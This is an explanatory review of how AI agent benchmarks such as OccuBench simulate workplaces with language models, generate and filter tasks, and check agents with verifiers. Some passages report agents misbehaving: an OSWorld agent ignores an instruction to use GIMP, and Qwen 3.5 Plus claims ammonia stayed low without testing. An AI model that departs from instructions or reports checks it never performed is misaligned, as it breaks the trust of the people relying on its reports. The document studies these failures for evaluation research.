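Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of fields reflects "methodological convenience" more than employment or economic value. Researchers favour work that they can easily describe in an instruction and check automatically. The SWE-bench, OSWorld and τ-bench papers all give reasons of this kind for their choices.

But a field can be both convenient to test and valuable. Programming is a huge market, and people who build environments told Barber and Denain that laboratories want tasks that are both valuable and measurable. These builders expected rapid growth in environments for office work such as expense reports and customer records. The word "convenience" also understates the barriers. Even a university team willing to spend another month writing checks of an agent's work can't grant itself access to a hospital's records system.

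Physical work doesn't explain the gap in mostly digital fields such as management and law, even if it makes up much of the work that public test environments don't cover. Special hardware explains little of the gap in software, since it rules out only 4% of the programs in the Gym-Anything count.

A better reply is that programming skill carries over to other fields, so progress on programming benchmarks helps accountants and engineers too. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, because people in many occupations can use software to do their work. In an example from OSWorld, an agent was told to cut a clip from a video with the image editor GIMP but used a command-line tool instead. It got the clip, but disregarding the instruction could matter a great deal in a workplace where the approved system keeps the records.

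Wang and colleagues also object that general programming tests miss much of what is specific to other fields. An agent that writes excellent code may not know which customs declarations to check more closely. Measuring how far programming skill carries over to customs work would require a test in customs work.

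## Simulating a workplace with a language model

A team that has no copy of a customs system can use a language model to simulate one. The agent calls its tools as usual, and the model writes the responses that the system might have returned. This avoids most of the obstacles. Nobody has to pay for a licence, release patients' records or connect an insulin pump, and starting a new conversation undoes everything the agent did.

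In April 2026, Hu and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team and the Chinese University of Hong Kong published OccuBench, a benchmark that works this way. It has 382 task instances in 100 scenarios, which cover 65 professional domains in 10 industries. On average, an instance comes with 5.5 tools and involves 16.2 tool calls.

| Industry | Example scenario | One instance |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture and environment | Endangered species monitoring | Send a drone to check on a rhino after an intrusion alert |
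| Business and enterprise | Insurance claim adjudication | Settle a homeowner's hurricane claim |
| Commerce and consumer | Food recall traceability | Recall tomatoes contaminated with salmonella |
| Education and culture | News source fact checking | Corroborate a tip about altered school grades |
| Healthcare and life sciences | Pharmacy prescription verification | Decide whether to dispense an opioid |
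| Industrial and engineering | Quality defect root cause analysis | Find the faulty part behind a contaminated tank |
| Public service and governance | Wildfire evacuation coordination | Evacuate a prison |
| Science and research | Telescope observation scheduling | Photograph a binary star with disk space for one attempt |
| Technology and IT | Software pipeline failure recovery | Return a fraud-detection service to its last stable version |
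| Transportation and logistics | Ship cargo loading optimisation | Secure a 182-ton transformer on deck |

OccuBench is far broader than τ-bench, but it averages fewer than four instances per scenario. Even if every scenario matched an O*NET task exactly, the average scenario would fall below Mercor's threshold of five items.

The tools are invented too. In the cargo scenario, an agent can lift a 460-ton load onto a ship by calling `execute_heavy_lift_operation`. At a real port, it would have to use several systems and talk to a crane operator. OccuBench therefore tests whether an agent makes the right decisions when it has convenient tools, not whether it can operate the software that people in the field use.

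### How the simulator works

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and Python code plays the airline. OccuBench replaces the code with a language model as well. Hu and colleagues write one step of the simulation as:

(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = f(sₜ, aₜ; c)

As in τ-bench, the step leads from a state and a tool call to a new state and an observation. But f is now a language model, by default a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and it needs a configuration, c, that defines the workplace. The configuration has four parts:

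- The system prompt tells the model to act as the environment and gives the rules for doing so.
- The tool schema lists the tools and the arguments that each one takes.
- The initial state contains the facts at the start, such as which patient is in which room.
- The state description explains what the items in that state mean.

Hu and colleagues call the result a language environment simulator. In the first version of their paper, they called it a language world model, and that name is still more common in related work.

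The formula contains a state, but no program stores one. After the start, the state exists only in the conversation. For each tool call, the model receives the configuration and all the earlier calls and responses, and writes the next response:

oₜ₊₁ = f(c, a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, …, aₜ)

A language model simulating a hospital has no database field to update when an agent discharges a patient. If the agent later asks which rooms are free, the model has to find the discharge in the conversation and infer that the patient's room is now free. Some changes are harder to track. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which may produce no informative message. A later attempt to open the file should still fail, so the model has to account for an effect that none of its earlier responses mentioned.

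Unlike τ-bench's code, a language model may also respond differently to the same call on another run.

### A delivery, step by step

One instance of the last-mile delivery scenario puts the agent in charge of a delivery vehicle in Chicago. It has to take the shipment with the highest number to 900 N Michigan Shops, use the Walton Street access point, and keep the battery above 15% at all times. It has six tools:

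- `get_vehicle_telemetry` returns the battery level and location.
- `query_inventory` lists the packages.
- `geocode_delivery_node` turns an address into a point that the vehicle can drive to.
- `execute_recharge` charges the battery to 100%.
- `move_to_node` drives the vehicle to a point.
- `complete_delivery` hands over a package.

Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 both started with the first three tools, and the simulator gave them the same information. The vehicle was at a cargo depot at O'Hare with 28% charge. It carried packages MED-602, MED-615, MED-609 and GEN-550, so MED-615 was the one to deliver. The address corresponded to a point called `NODE_WALTON_ST_900_NAV`. Both agents then made the same three remaining calls, but not in the same order:

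| Call | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | `execute_recharge`: battery 100% | `move_to_node`: arrived, battery 12.5% |
| 5 | `move_to_node`: arrived, battery 82% | `execute_recharge`: battery 100% |
| 6 | `complete_delivery`: delivered | `complete_delivery`: delivered |

DeepSeek V3.2 failed because it arrived with less than 15% charge. Recharging afterwards did not help, since the battery had to stay at 15% or more for the whole trip. None of the tools showed how much charge the trip would use. Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned that the trip might take the battery below the limit, so it recharged first.

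Both agents deliver the right package, and DeepSeek V3.2 even ends with the fuller battery. A check of the final state alone, like τ-bench's database check, would have passed both, so the verifier has to check the trajectory to distinguish them.

The battery levels also show that a language model can simulate an environment inconsistently. Both vehicles made the same trip, but one used 18 percentage points of charge and the other used 15.5. Code would normally calculate the same consumption for both, whereas the simulator seems to have made up a plausible figure each time. The discrepancy didn't affect the outcome here, because any trip that used 13 points or more would have broken the rule. But if the simulator had generated a figure of 12 points for DeepSeek V3.2, the same careless decision would have left the battery at 16%, and the agent could have passed.

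### Whether a language model can play the part

Hu and colleagues give four reasons for thinking that language models can simulate workplaces. Models contain information about the formats in which software returns data, contain a lot of information about many professions, can track a changing state, and can respond sensibly to actions that nobody planned for. Other researchers have produced evidence on all four, but only for environments they could compare with real ones.

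Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on OccuBench, made the largest comparison in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. They recorded agents in real terminals, browsers, phones and other software, then gave a model the record up to a certain point, along with the agent's next action, and had it predict the response. GPT-5.2 rated the predictions against the real responses for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. It did not penalise wrong guesses about unpredictable details, such as timestamps.

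The best model averaged 58.7 out of 100 across 2,170 test cases. The team had trained it specifically to simulate environments, but GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 without such training. These scores are average ratings, not percentages of correct responses. Newer general-purpose models may not be much better at simulating environments. Long and colleagues ran part of the same test on GPT-5.6 Sol in October 2026, and it scored within three points of GPT-5.4 in all four types of environment.

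Format is the best supported of the four reasons. Zuo and colleagues used three models as judges, and all three rated format and consistency highest and factuality lowest.

The low factuality ratings are weak evidence against the argument from professional knowledge. Models did worst at simulating web searches, where the best score was 37.8, but that test was harsher than OccuBench requires because the model had to match what was really on the web. An invented delivery depot has no real inventory to match. OccuBench's simulator has to reflect how the work is done, for example that a pharmacist should check a patient's history before dispensing an opioid. The comparison also covers only software environments that researchers could already run, so it offers little evidence about pharmacies or customs offices.

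The evidence on whether language models can keep track of state is mixed. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) found that GPT-4 correctly simulated at most 59.9% of the non-trivial changes in a set of text games, and concluded that models were not yet reliable simulators. Models have since improved a lot. In one example, a simulator trained by Zuo and colleagues kept user and page identifiers consistent over nine calls to a simulated Notion workspace. They also found that simulation gets worse without a sufficiently detailed initial state, which supports Hu and colleagues' decision to include one in the configuration.

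Long and colleagues found a more serious problem in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Their agent completed 93% of the tasks in the real game and 97% when a language model simulated it. But when they replayed the actions from the simulated attempts in the real game, only 3% of the attempts succeeded. In one attempt, the agent tried to put down a tissue box with a command that the game doesn't support. The simulator accepted the command, and the rest of the simulation followed consistently from an event that could not have happened in the game. In a second game, about science experiments, the agent completed 92.5% of tasks in simulation, but only 45% of the attempts worked on replay.

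A system called Trace2Env learns about an environment from recordings of earlier attempts. For each action, a language model looks up relevant recordings and proposes both a response and a list of changes to a stored state. A program checks the changes before saving them. This approach raised the success rate on replay from 3% to 85% in ALFWorld and from 45% to 60% in the science game.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from storing the state. In the tissue box example, the simulator's first mistake was about the game's rules, not something it had forgotten. In single-step tests on seven other environments, the state-keeping program alone raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by only 1.3 points, while adding knowledge from the recordings to the prompt raised it by 4.8. However, these tests gave the model the correct history at every step, so they could not show how errors accumulate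 over a long attempt.

The 3% is not an estimate of how often OccuBench goes wrong, because ALFWorld has rules that the simulator can get wrong without contradicting its instructions, while the configuration largely defines what is true in an OccuBench workplace. The result matters more for what a good score means in practice, since an agent can complete a simulated task with actions that would fail in the real system, and someone reading the simulated conversation might not notice.

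The tissue box also counts against the claim that models handle unexpected actions well. Ordinary software rejects unsupported commands, but the language model accepted one. Simulators can be too helpful in other ways. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) compared a real and a simulated version of the same office software. When an agent's action failed, the real version returned a short, fixed error message, while the simulated one explained the conflict, such as an overlap with a lunch break, which helped the agent correct its mistake. Such feedback is useful in training, but in a test it amounts to a hint. A simulator can also be too strict and invent a rule that blocks a correct action.

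### A field's logic without its data

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator models the logic of a field but not its data. In their example, the simulator responds to a drug interaction check with contraindications (reasons not to give a drug), as it should, but it generates the details instead of looking them up in a medical database.

Suppose a patient takes the blood thinner warfarin and a doctor prescribes an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. If the agent calls its `check_clinical_safety` tool, the simulator returns a warning about bleeding. An agent that never calls the tool, or that approves the prescription despite the warning, has made a bad decision. The test can detect this even if the simulator exaggerates the risk.

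But the simulator might report that there is no interaction. An agent that relies on the tool would approve the prescription and could pass, while an agent that refuses because of the interaction could fail. If the agent and the simulator make the same error about a drug, the test will not reveal it.

Simulator errors can also affect calculations. In OccuBench's opioid task, the agent must convert the patient's daily dose to morphine equivalents by multiplying the dose of each drug by a conversion factor. For a patient who takes 60 mg of oxycodone a day, the usual factor of 1.5 gives 90 mg. If the simulator's drug information wrongly gave a factor of 1, the result would be 60 mg, and a pharmacy that requires a second review at 90 mg would not carry one out.

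Hu and colleagues therefore say that OccuBench evaluates how an agent makes decisions, including whether it checks the right things in the right order. Where exact numbers are critical, they recommend testing in real environments as well. But decisions and numbers are not always easy to separate, as the made-up battery levels in the delivery case show.

Invented records are probably also tidier than real ones. In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent requested the details of a customer for whom the simulator had no record. The simulator reasoned that it could fill in the missing fields with "plausible data" and returned a date of birth, a credit card and an address at 123 Main St, New York. A real customer database would contain duplicates, old addresses and misspelt names, and dealing with these is part of many office jobs.

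### From training agents to testing them

Researchers used language models to simulate tools well before OccuBench, mostly to produce training data. ToolAlpaca, from 2023, is a collection of about 3,000 simulated examples of tool use. In ToolEmu, from the same year, a language model simulated the tools so that researchers could test agents for dangerous behaviour without giving them access to real accounts. OccuBench applies the method to a much wider range of professional work and measures whether agents complete it.

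Most of the recent research is still about training. In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on more than a million recorded website interactions and used it to generate practice material for agents. A small model trained on this material improved by 9.2 points on WebArena. Li and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini simulate office software and judge whether an agent had succeeded. An agent trained in this simulation later completed 64.7% of real tasks involving two applications, compared with 60.8% for one trained on the real software.

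A simulator can be useful for training without being realistic. Real search results often contain complete answers, but Zuo and colleagues instructed their simulator to leave them out so that the agent had to open the pages and read them. An agent trained with this simulator scored 50.3 out of 100 on a benchmark of real web searches, while one trained with a live search engine scored 45.6. In a benchmark, the same change would make the scores a worse measure of how agents perform with an ordinary search engine.

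Researchers who use a simulator for training can also test the finished agent in a real environment. When Zuo and colleagues ran their simulator without such special instructions, training in it lowered an agent's score on a benchmark of real software tools from 32.4% to 31.5%, so they could see that it hadn't helped. When the simulator is the test, its mistakes directly affect the agents' scores. Replaying the agents' actions in the real system, as Long and colleagues did, would expose many of these mistakes, but researchers simulate a workplace because they can't use the real system.

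## Generating tasks that can be solved and are neither trivial nor impossible

Writing a simulated workplace's tasks by hand, as Yao and colleagues did for τ-bench, would be impractical for 100 scenarios. Hu and colleagues instead had language models write OccuBench's tasks, attempt them and discard the unsuitable ones. A generated task may require an action that the tools don't support, or be so easy that every agent passes, and neither fault is obvious from the instruction.

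### How OccuBench produces a task

The pipeline works through these steps:

1. It divides each scenario into 16 sub-topics that do not overlap.
2. Each sub-topic gets a reference document on the field's terminology, workflows, constraints and unusual cases.
3. From the document, language models write the simulator's configuration, an instruction, the tools, a solution plan and a rubric.
4. An agent attempts the task several times with the plan and several times without it.
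5. A verifier compares each trajectory with the rubric and decides by majority vote.
6. When attempts fail, a repair module looks for the cause and changes the task, and the agent tries again.
7. A filter removes tasks that the agent always completes without the plan, tasks that it never completes and tasks with invalid tool definitions.

Tasks come in several levels of difficulty. The benchmark keeps the level at which the agent succeeded least often without the plan.

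In one of the finished tasks, an agent manages a fish farm before a cold front. It has to mix the water in a basin 5.2 metres deep until the temperature varies by less than 1.5°C and there is enough oxygen at every depth, without stirring up toxic substances from the bottom. A plan for this task might include measuring the water at several depths, mixing it at a suitable strength, reducing the feed and then testing the water near the bottom again. An agent given this plan only has to carry out the steps, while an agent without it has to know that mixing can bring up ammonia and that it should check afterwards.

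Comparing the agent's attempts with and without the plan helps to separate hard tasks from broken ones. If the agent fails on its own but succeeds with the plan, the task has a solution and the difficulty lies in finding it. If the agent fails even with the plan, the task, the plan or the rubric may be faulty. *CLI-Universe* (2026), a system that generates command-line tasks, makes the same comparison using a hint instead of a plan.

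Hu and colleagues say that the agent attempts each task "multiple times", but they don't give the number or name the agent. They also don't say how many tasks each filter removed. The 100 scenarios have 1,600 sub-topics in total, and the finished benchmark has 382 task instances, so at least three-quarters of the sub-topics have none. The benchmark lost little if most of the missing tasks were too easy, but it may have lost some of the most demanding work in each field if most of them looked impossible.

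### What a successful attempt establishes

Hu and colleagues say their tasks are guaranteed to be solvable. The evidence is that an attempt passed one verifier's check in a workplace that Gemini 3 Flash simulated.

The simulator may have allowed something that its own configuration rules out, like the unsupported command in ALFWorld. It may also respond differently next time, so that the same actions no longer work. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a task that is solvable with one simulator can become unsolvable with another.

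The verifier may pass a failed attempt, which matters a lot if a single pass is enough to keep a task. Suppose a task has no solution and the verifier wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts, independently each time. The chance that at least one of k attempts passes is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23% for five attempts and 40% for ten. Extra attempts therefore weaken the evidence that a task is solvable, because each one adds another chance of a false pass.

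Requiring several passes largely solves this problem. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks for agents that use web services, and accepts a task only if a reference agent passes at least 3 of 10 attempts. With the same 5% error rate, an impossible task would be accepted about 1% of the time.

OccuBench's majority vote should also reduce errors, but only if the votes are reasonably independent. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Three runs of the same model would not be independent. The model judge in Im's study of τ²-bench nearly always repeated its own verdicts but often disagreed with the database check, so three votes from it would nearly always be unanimous, even when wrong. Hu and colleagues do not say whether their votes come from different models.

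### Solutions that a program can run

When the environment is ordinary code, a program can check solvability more rigorously. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) at Apple describe SynthAPI, which has a language model write small apps in Python, along with tasks for training agents. Each task has a starting database Db⁰, a verifier v and a solution program π*. SynthAPI keeps the task only if:

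v(Db⁰) = 0 and v(Exec(π*, Db⁰)) = 1

The verifier must reject the starting database and accept the database produced by running the solution program. If the task is to buy a red mug, the verifier must reject a database with no orders and accept one in which the program has bought the mug. The first condition excludes tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, which were a serious problem in the airline half of τ-bench. The second shows that some sequence of actions leads to a pass, which anyone can confirm by rerunning the program.

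But the solution program can read the whole database, while the agent has to find information with its tools. If the mug's product number is in the database but no tool returns it, the program can buy the mug and the agent can't. *ProgAgent* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), which also generates training tasks, avoids this by requiring a solution that uses only the tools provided.

A solution program also can't show that the verifier matches the instruction. In SynthAPI, the same model writes the instruction, the verifier and the solution. If the instruction asks for a red mug but the verifier accepts any mug, a solution that buys a red one will pass, but so will an agent that buys a blue one. Wan and colleagues therefore test each verifier on three attempts: one that does nothing, a correct one, and a sabotaged one in which they have corrupted the evidence for each check. Only the correct attempt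 may pass. In the mug example, they might change the colour in the order.

In *ToolSpace*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) start with the solution and write the task afterwards. They collect records of agents using tools, mostly real ones, and work out which calls depend on the results of others. Their program then builds a long chain of calls, executing each one and undoing those that fail. A language model writes a task description based on what the chain accomplishes, without naming the tools or their order. It also writes checks on the final state, important intermediate states and the output. The program reruns the chain from the initial state and keeps the task only if every check passes.

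No agent has to solve such a task to prove it solvable, so the method can produce tasks too hard for any current agent. Dong and colleagues used it to make a harder version of AutomationBench, a test of automating office workflows. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26.3% on the harder version, compared with 59.2% on the original. The replay doesn't show that the instruction gives an agent enough information to find the solution, so three doctoral-level experts reviewed the tasks for this benchmark and a similar banking one. Each task needed approval from two of them.

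The experts agreed with each other 93.1% of the time, but their review must have been quick. Each expert reviewed all the candidate tasks over two days, and 398 tasks made it into the two benchmarks. Assuming eight-hour days, each expert had an average of less than two and a half minutes to review a task and its verification script. On the harder version of AutomationBench, agents needed an average of 56 to 61 tool calls per task.

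OccuBench can't use these methods without changes, because a replay is conclusive only if the same action always gets the same response. A plan that passes in one simulated conversation may fail in the next, so repeated attempts can show only how often it passes.

### Choosing tasks by how often an agent succeeds

If all the agents pass a task, or all fail it, the task can't show which of them is better. Filtering out such tasks makes a benchmark cheaper to run without losing information about how the agents compare. But a pipeline runs only a few attempts at each task, so it has to estimate the difficulty.

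Suppose that the reference agent completes a task with probability p each time, independently of its other attempts. It completes all k attempts with probability p^k and none of them with probability (1 − p)^k. If the pipeline discards the task in both cases, the chance that the task survives is:

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

For k = 5 and p = 0.5, this is 1 − 0.03125 − 0.03125, or about 94%. For p = 0.9, it is 1 − 0.59049 − 0.00001, or about 41%.

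| Agent's true completion rate | Survives 3 attempts | Survives 5 attempts | Survives 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 90% or 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 99% or 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |

With five attempts, the filter would remove most tasks that the agent completes nine times in ten. It would also remove most tasks that the agent completes one time in ten, treating them as unsolvable. More attempts would keep many of these tasks in the benchmark.

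For ProgAgent, Li and colleagues run a reference agent eight times and keep a task if the success rate is above 0 and below 0.8, or one to six successes. The task has to meet this standard in each of four versions with increasing amounts of data. A version that the agent completes 90% of the time would meet it 19% of the time, whereas OccuBench's rule, applied to eight attempts, would keep such a task 57% of the time.

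Keeping the level with the lowest observed success rate introduces another error. Suppose a task has three levels and the agent's true success rate on each is 50%. With five attempts per level, the observed rates will differ by chance, and the lowest of the three, which the pipeline records, will average 32%. Levels usually differ in difficulty, which makes the choice more meaningful, but the lowest observed rate will still tend to be too low.

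This does not bias the published scores if they come from fresh attempts, but the tasks will turn out easier than they seemed during calibration. The weakest of the 15 models that Hu and colleagues tested completed 53.4% of the tasks, which is a high rate for the hardest available versions. However, the reference agent may have been weaker than all 15 models.

A more serious problem is that selecting for low success rates also selects for faulty tasks. Suppose 5% of levels have a rubric that rejects most correct attempts. If each task has three levels and the pipeline always picks the one with the lowest success rate, about 14% of the selected levels could be faulty, because a task with any faulty level would usually end up with that one. Removing tasks with a 0% success rate catches only the faults that make every attempt fail.

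Wan and colleagues found that a low pass rate doesn't distinguish a hard task from a flawed one. When they added obstacles to make tasks harder, agents worked out the ones that the documentation or error messages revealed. When nothing revealed the obstacles, the reference agent's success rate fell to zero. The researchers therefore banned hidden requirements, since a reckless agent might guess one correctly while a careful agent stops and reports that it can't continue. Making the work longer did make it harder. On average, 19 models passed 93% of attempts at single tasks, but only 74% at chains of 20.

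The line between a hard requirement and a hidden one isn't always clear. In the fish farm task, Qwen 3.5 Plus reached the required temperature and oxygen levels but failed because it reported that ammonia had stayed low without testing the bottom water again. The instruction is to avoid stirring up toxic substances, and it doesn't explicitly require testing for them afterwards. A fish farmer would probably agree with the rubric, but the more a rubric relies on such unstated expectations, the more it matters whether professionals share them.

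### What disappears with the tasks at 0%

Some tasks that the reference agent never completes are broken, and others are too difficult for it. Discarding both kinds limits the benchmark to tasks that this agent can complete at least occasionally. The benchmark may therefore test little of the hardest work in an occupation, and better agents will reach the maximum score sooner.

Hu and colleagues don't make clear whether attempts with the plan count towards the 0%, and this affects how many tasks OccuBench loses in this way. If only unaided attempts count, it loses every task that the reference agent couldn't solve by itself. If aided attempts count too, it would lose only tasks that the agent can't carry out even with the plan. For example, a task that the agent never completes alone but completes half the time with the plan would have a 97% chance of at least one success in five aided attempts.

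Including tasks that may be impossible can lower scores considerably. In APIFlow-Bench, all 19 models failed the same 18 of the 226 chains, even though each of those chains has a reference solution that passes the verifier. Wan and colleagues do not know whether the 18 chains are very hard or have instructions that omit something. Excluding them raises the average pass rate on chains of 20 tasks from 61% to 74%.

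One alternative is to keep tasks that no attempt solves if there is separate evidence that they are valid. *AutoSciBench* (2026), which generates data analysis tasks, makes three attempts at each and has a model judge whether the question and data support a single answer. If the model approves the task and all three attempts fail, the task is labeled "hard" and kept. But the model may approve a flawed task, and there is no successful attempt to expose the mistake.

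Another option is to give the model that writes the task an advantage over the agent that has to solve it. *A Decade in a Day* (2026), which generates tasks for desktop software, warns that the task-writing model's ability otherwise limits how difficult a task can be. That model can build the solution to a 3D modelling task with a programming library, whereas the agent must use the application Blender. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) has several different agents attempt each task, so a task is less likely to be discarded because of one agent's weakness.

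The choice of reference agents can also affect how models rank. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) considers benchmarks that keep only the questions that few models in a panel can answer. Suppose a benchmark keeps a question only if fewer than two of four panel models answer it correctly. If exactly one of the first three models is right, the benchmark drops the question when the fourth is also right and keeps it when the fourth is wrong. Being on the panel can therefore lower a model's score but never raise it, as long as the benchmark scores the same answers it used for selection. Li also found a small disadvantage for models closely related to those on the panel.

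For most models, the main effect of removing easy tasks may be lower scores. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) started with 2,665 questions about Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models answered incorrectly. The seven models' average score fell from 73.2% to 57.9%. The score of an eighth model, not used in the selection, fell from 72.0% to 59.0%, moving from just below the average to just above it. These were knowledge questions, and the effect on agent tasks could be different.

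In OccuBench, removing the tasks that the reference agent always completes lowers that agent's score, as does choosing the levels where it does worst, but removing the tasks it never completes raises its score. Without knowing which agent Hu and colleagues used, one can't tell whether the filtering helped or hurt any of the 15 models.

### Verifiers that give the wrong verdict

Solvability checks and difficulty estimates both depend on the verifier, so an error in the verifier affects both. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found a serious example while using τ-bench. The benchmark's scoring function resets the database and performs the correct actions to determine the correct end state, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. The first score is still right, because the function records the agent's database before resetting it. But Chen's harness scored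 each attempt again after the conversation had ended, when the database already contained the correct solution.

The database check was then comparing the correct solution with itself, and it passed 4,194 of 4,320 attempts at 30 retail tasks. Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database and found that only 2,883 attempts should have passed. The correction lowered the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. The four agents each lost between 24 and 34 percentage points, and a different agent came first.

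The fault was in how Chen's harness used the function, so it does not mean τ-bench's own scores are wrong. But as another side effect, the function adds the correct actions to the agent's record. Chen cites an audit of 2,334 public records of airline attempts, of which 1,523 ended with these added actions. In 58 of them, the complete solution appears even though the agent called no tools. Anyone reading those records to learn how the agent worked could easily mistake the added actions for the agent's own.

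Chen also tested whether a set of eight checks could detect faults in a scoring function. He introduced seven kinds of fault, such as a function that passes every attempt or one that ignores the database. The checks caught the fault in 54 of the 57 combinations of fault and test domain where the altered function behaved differently from the original. All three misses involved a function that suppressed its own errors. In a further test, no check detected a function that was too lenient about numbers. Chen invented all the faults, so these results do not show how often real scoring functions are faulty or how many of their faults such checks would catch.

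A verifier that passes automatic checks can still make mistakes. Wan and colleagues tested their verifiers with blank, correct and sabotaged attempts. A reviewer then looked for correct solutions that the verifiers would reject and wrong ones that they would accept, and found six ways to fool them. Only one reviewer went through the benchmark, and only once, so there may be more.

Generated verifiers can be too strict as well as too lenient. *CLI-Universe* generated its own tests for existing tasks that had official solutions, and the official solutions failed those tests on 9% of the sampled tasks.

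OccuBench's verifier works from a rubric, so a leftover database can't cause the errors it caused in Chen's harness. But some of the same tests would be easy to apply. For the fish farm, one could take a successful trajectory, remove the last water test, and leave in the confident report about ammonia. If the verifier still passes the attempt, it is grading the report rather than the work.

### Whether generated tasks resemble real work

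A solvable task with a perfect verifier may still represent an occupation poorly. Dong and colleagues object that when a language model invents a database and then tools for it, the tools may work differently from those in real software. They also point out that generated tasks rarely involve more than one environment, although real work often does.

Some of this simplification makes tasks easier to check. SynthAPI's instructions are unambiguous, never require the agent to ask the user anything, and involve a single app. If a manager asks an assistant to "sort out the travel for next week", several bookings might be acceptable, and the assistant would probably have to ask questions first. A verifier that checks for one final state can't handle this, so a pipeline that requires clear verification will tend to leave such requests out.

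OccuBench's instructions vary in how much they leave to the agent. The instructions for the telescope task specify that the telescope is tracking the wrong star, what temperature the camera needs, and that the disk has room for only one attempt. At a real observatory, noticing these things would be a large part of the work. The food recall task leaves more to the agent, which has to decide from the sanitation records whether to recall neighbouring batches too, and from the delivery status whether to intercept a package or warn the customer directly.

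A model that writes 16 tasks about pharmacies from a short prompt might produce much the same task 16 times with different drug names. Hu and colleagues' best answer to this objection is to give the model separate reference documents on different sub-topics, which make repetition less likely and provide specialised material. The opioid task, for example, involves converting doses to morphine equivalents, consulting a prescription monitoring database and applying the legal duty to question a suspicious prescription, all of which are part of a pharmacist's job.

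This is a good reason to expect variety, but it doesn't show that the tasks are typical of the occupation or even correct. The telescope instruction gives the star's coordinates as an azimuth and an altitude, which change continuously as the Earth turns. An astronomer would normally use the star's fixed position on the sky instead. The mistake may not affect which agents pass, but a document about astronomy did not prevent it, and the automatic pipeline has no step where an astronomer would see it.

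Even simplified tasks can reveal weaknesses. An agent that recharges a delivery vehicle too late, despite having six convenient tools and a clear instruction, gives little reason to trust it with a real fleet. Success is harder to interpret because the real job also involves things the task leaves out.

Other projects stay closer to real work, but they need more material or more people. ToolSpace takes its tool sequences from recorded use, which requires software that agents can already reach. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling), bases its tasks on published papers and real operational scenarios. An agent must then solve each task with only the information that the tested agents will have. Human reviewers then inspect the data, instruction, reference solution and verifier, and look for shortcuts. Reviewing OccuBench's tasks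 in the same way would require people who know each of its 65 fields, including prisons, fish farms and pharmacies.

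## How far a simulated environment can be trusted

Hu and colleagues generated, checked and scored OccuBench's tasks in workplaces that Gemini 3 Flash simulated. When they had other models simulate the same workplaces, the agents' scores changed, in one case falling by more than half.

### The same tasks under three simulators

Hu and colleagues ran eight agents with each of three simulators. The table gives completion rates.

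| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash as simulator | Qwen 3.5 Plus as simulator | GPT-5.2 as simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 74.3% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 68.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 66.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9% | 61.8% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 65.2% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 52.4% | 23.0% |
| GLM-5 | 62.6% | 64.1% | 23.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
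| Average | 67.9% | 63.4% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 was the best agent under every simulator, but agents did far worse when GPT-5.2 was the simulator. Hu and colleagues conclude that a strong agent is not necessarily a strong simulator.

The comparison favours Gemini 3 Flash, because the pipeline kept only tasks that an agent could complete with that model as the simulator. Another simulator could be just as accurate and still produce lower scores, because the pipeline did not remove the tasks that are impossible with that simulator. This may explain the 4.5-point difference between Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole drop under GPT-5.2.

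Hu and colleagues put more weight on the ranking of the agents. Eight agents make 28 pairs, and in 24 of them (85.7%) the same agent is ahead under Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus. Two random rankings would agree on about half the pairs, so a rank correlation is easier to interpret. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number in disagreement, divided by the total:

τ = (24 − 4) / 28 = 0.71

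The simulators agree fairly strongly. Hu and colleagues say that all four disagreements involve mid-ranked agents with small gaps between them, but this is inconsistent with their own figures. Kimi K2.5 beats MiniMax M2.7, the lowest-ranked agent, by 10.2 points under Gemini 3 Flash and loses to it by 2.3 under Qwen 3.5 Plus. It beats GLM-5 by 1.5 points under Gemini and loses to it by 11.7 under Qwen.

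A bigger problem is that a bad simulator can also produce this kind of agreement. In the same table, Qwen 3.5 Plus and GPT-5.2 put 23 of the 28 pairs in the same order, only one fewer than the two simulators that Hu and colleagues consider reliable. Rankings may therefore stay largely the same despite a lot of simulator error. That helps someone choosing between agents, but it also means that a stable ranking is little evidence that the completion rates are right.

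Two simulators can also agree because they make the same mistakes. *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models manage other people's emotions, ranked models using two simulators. The two rankings correlated at 0.93 when the models that served as simulators were excluded. They correlated less with a ranking by human judges, at 0.82 and 0.70. Hu and colleagues compare their simulators only with each other.

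### Three failures blamed on the simulator

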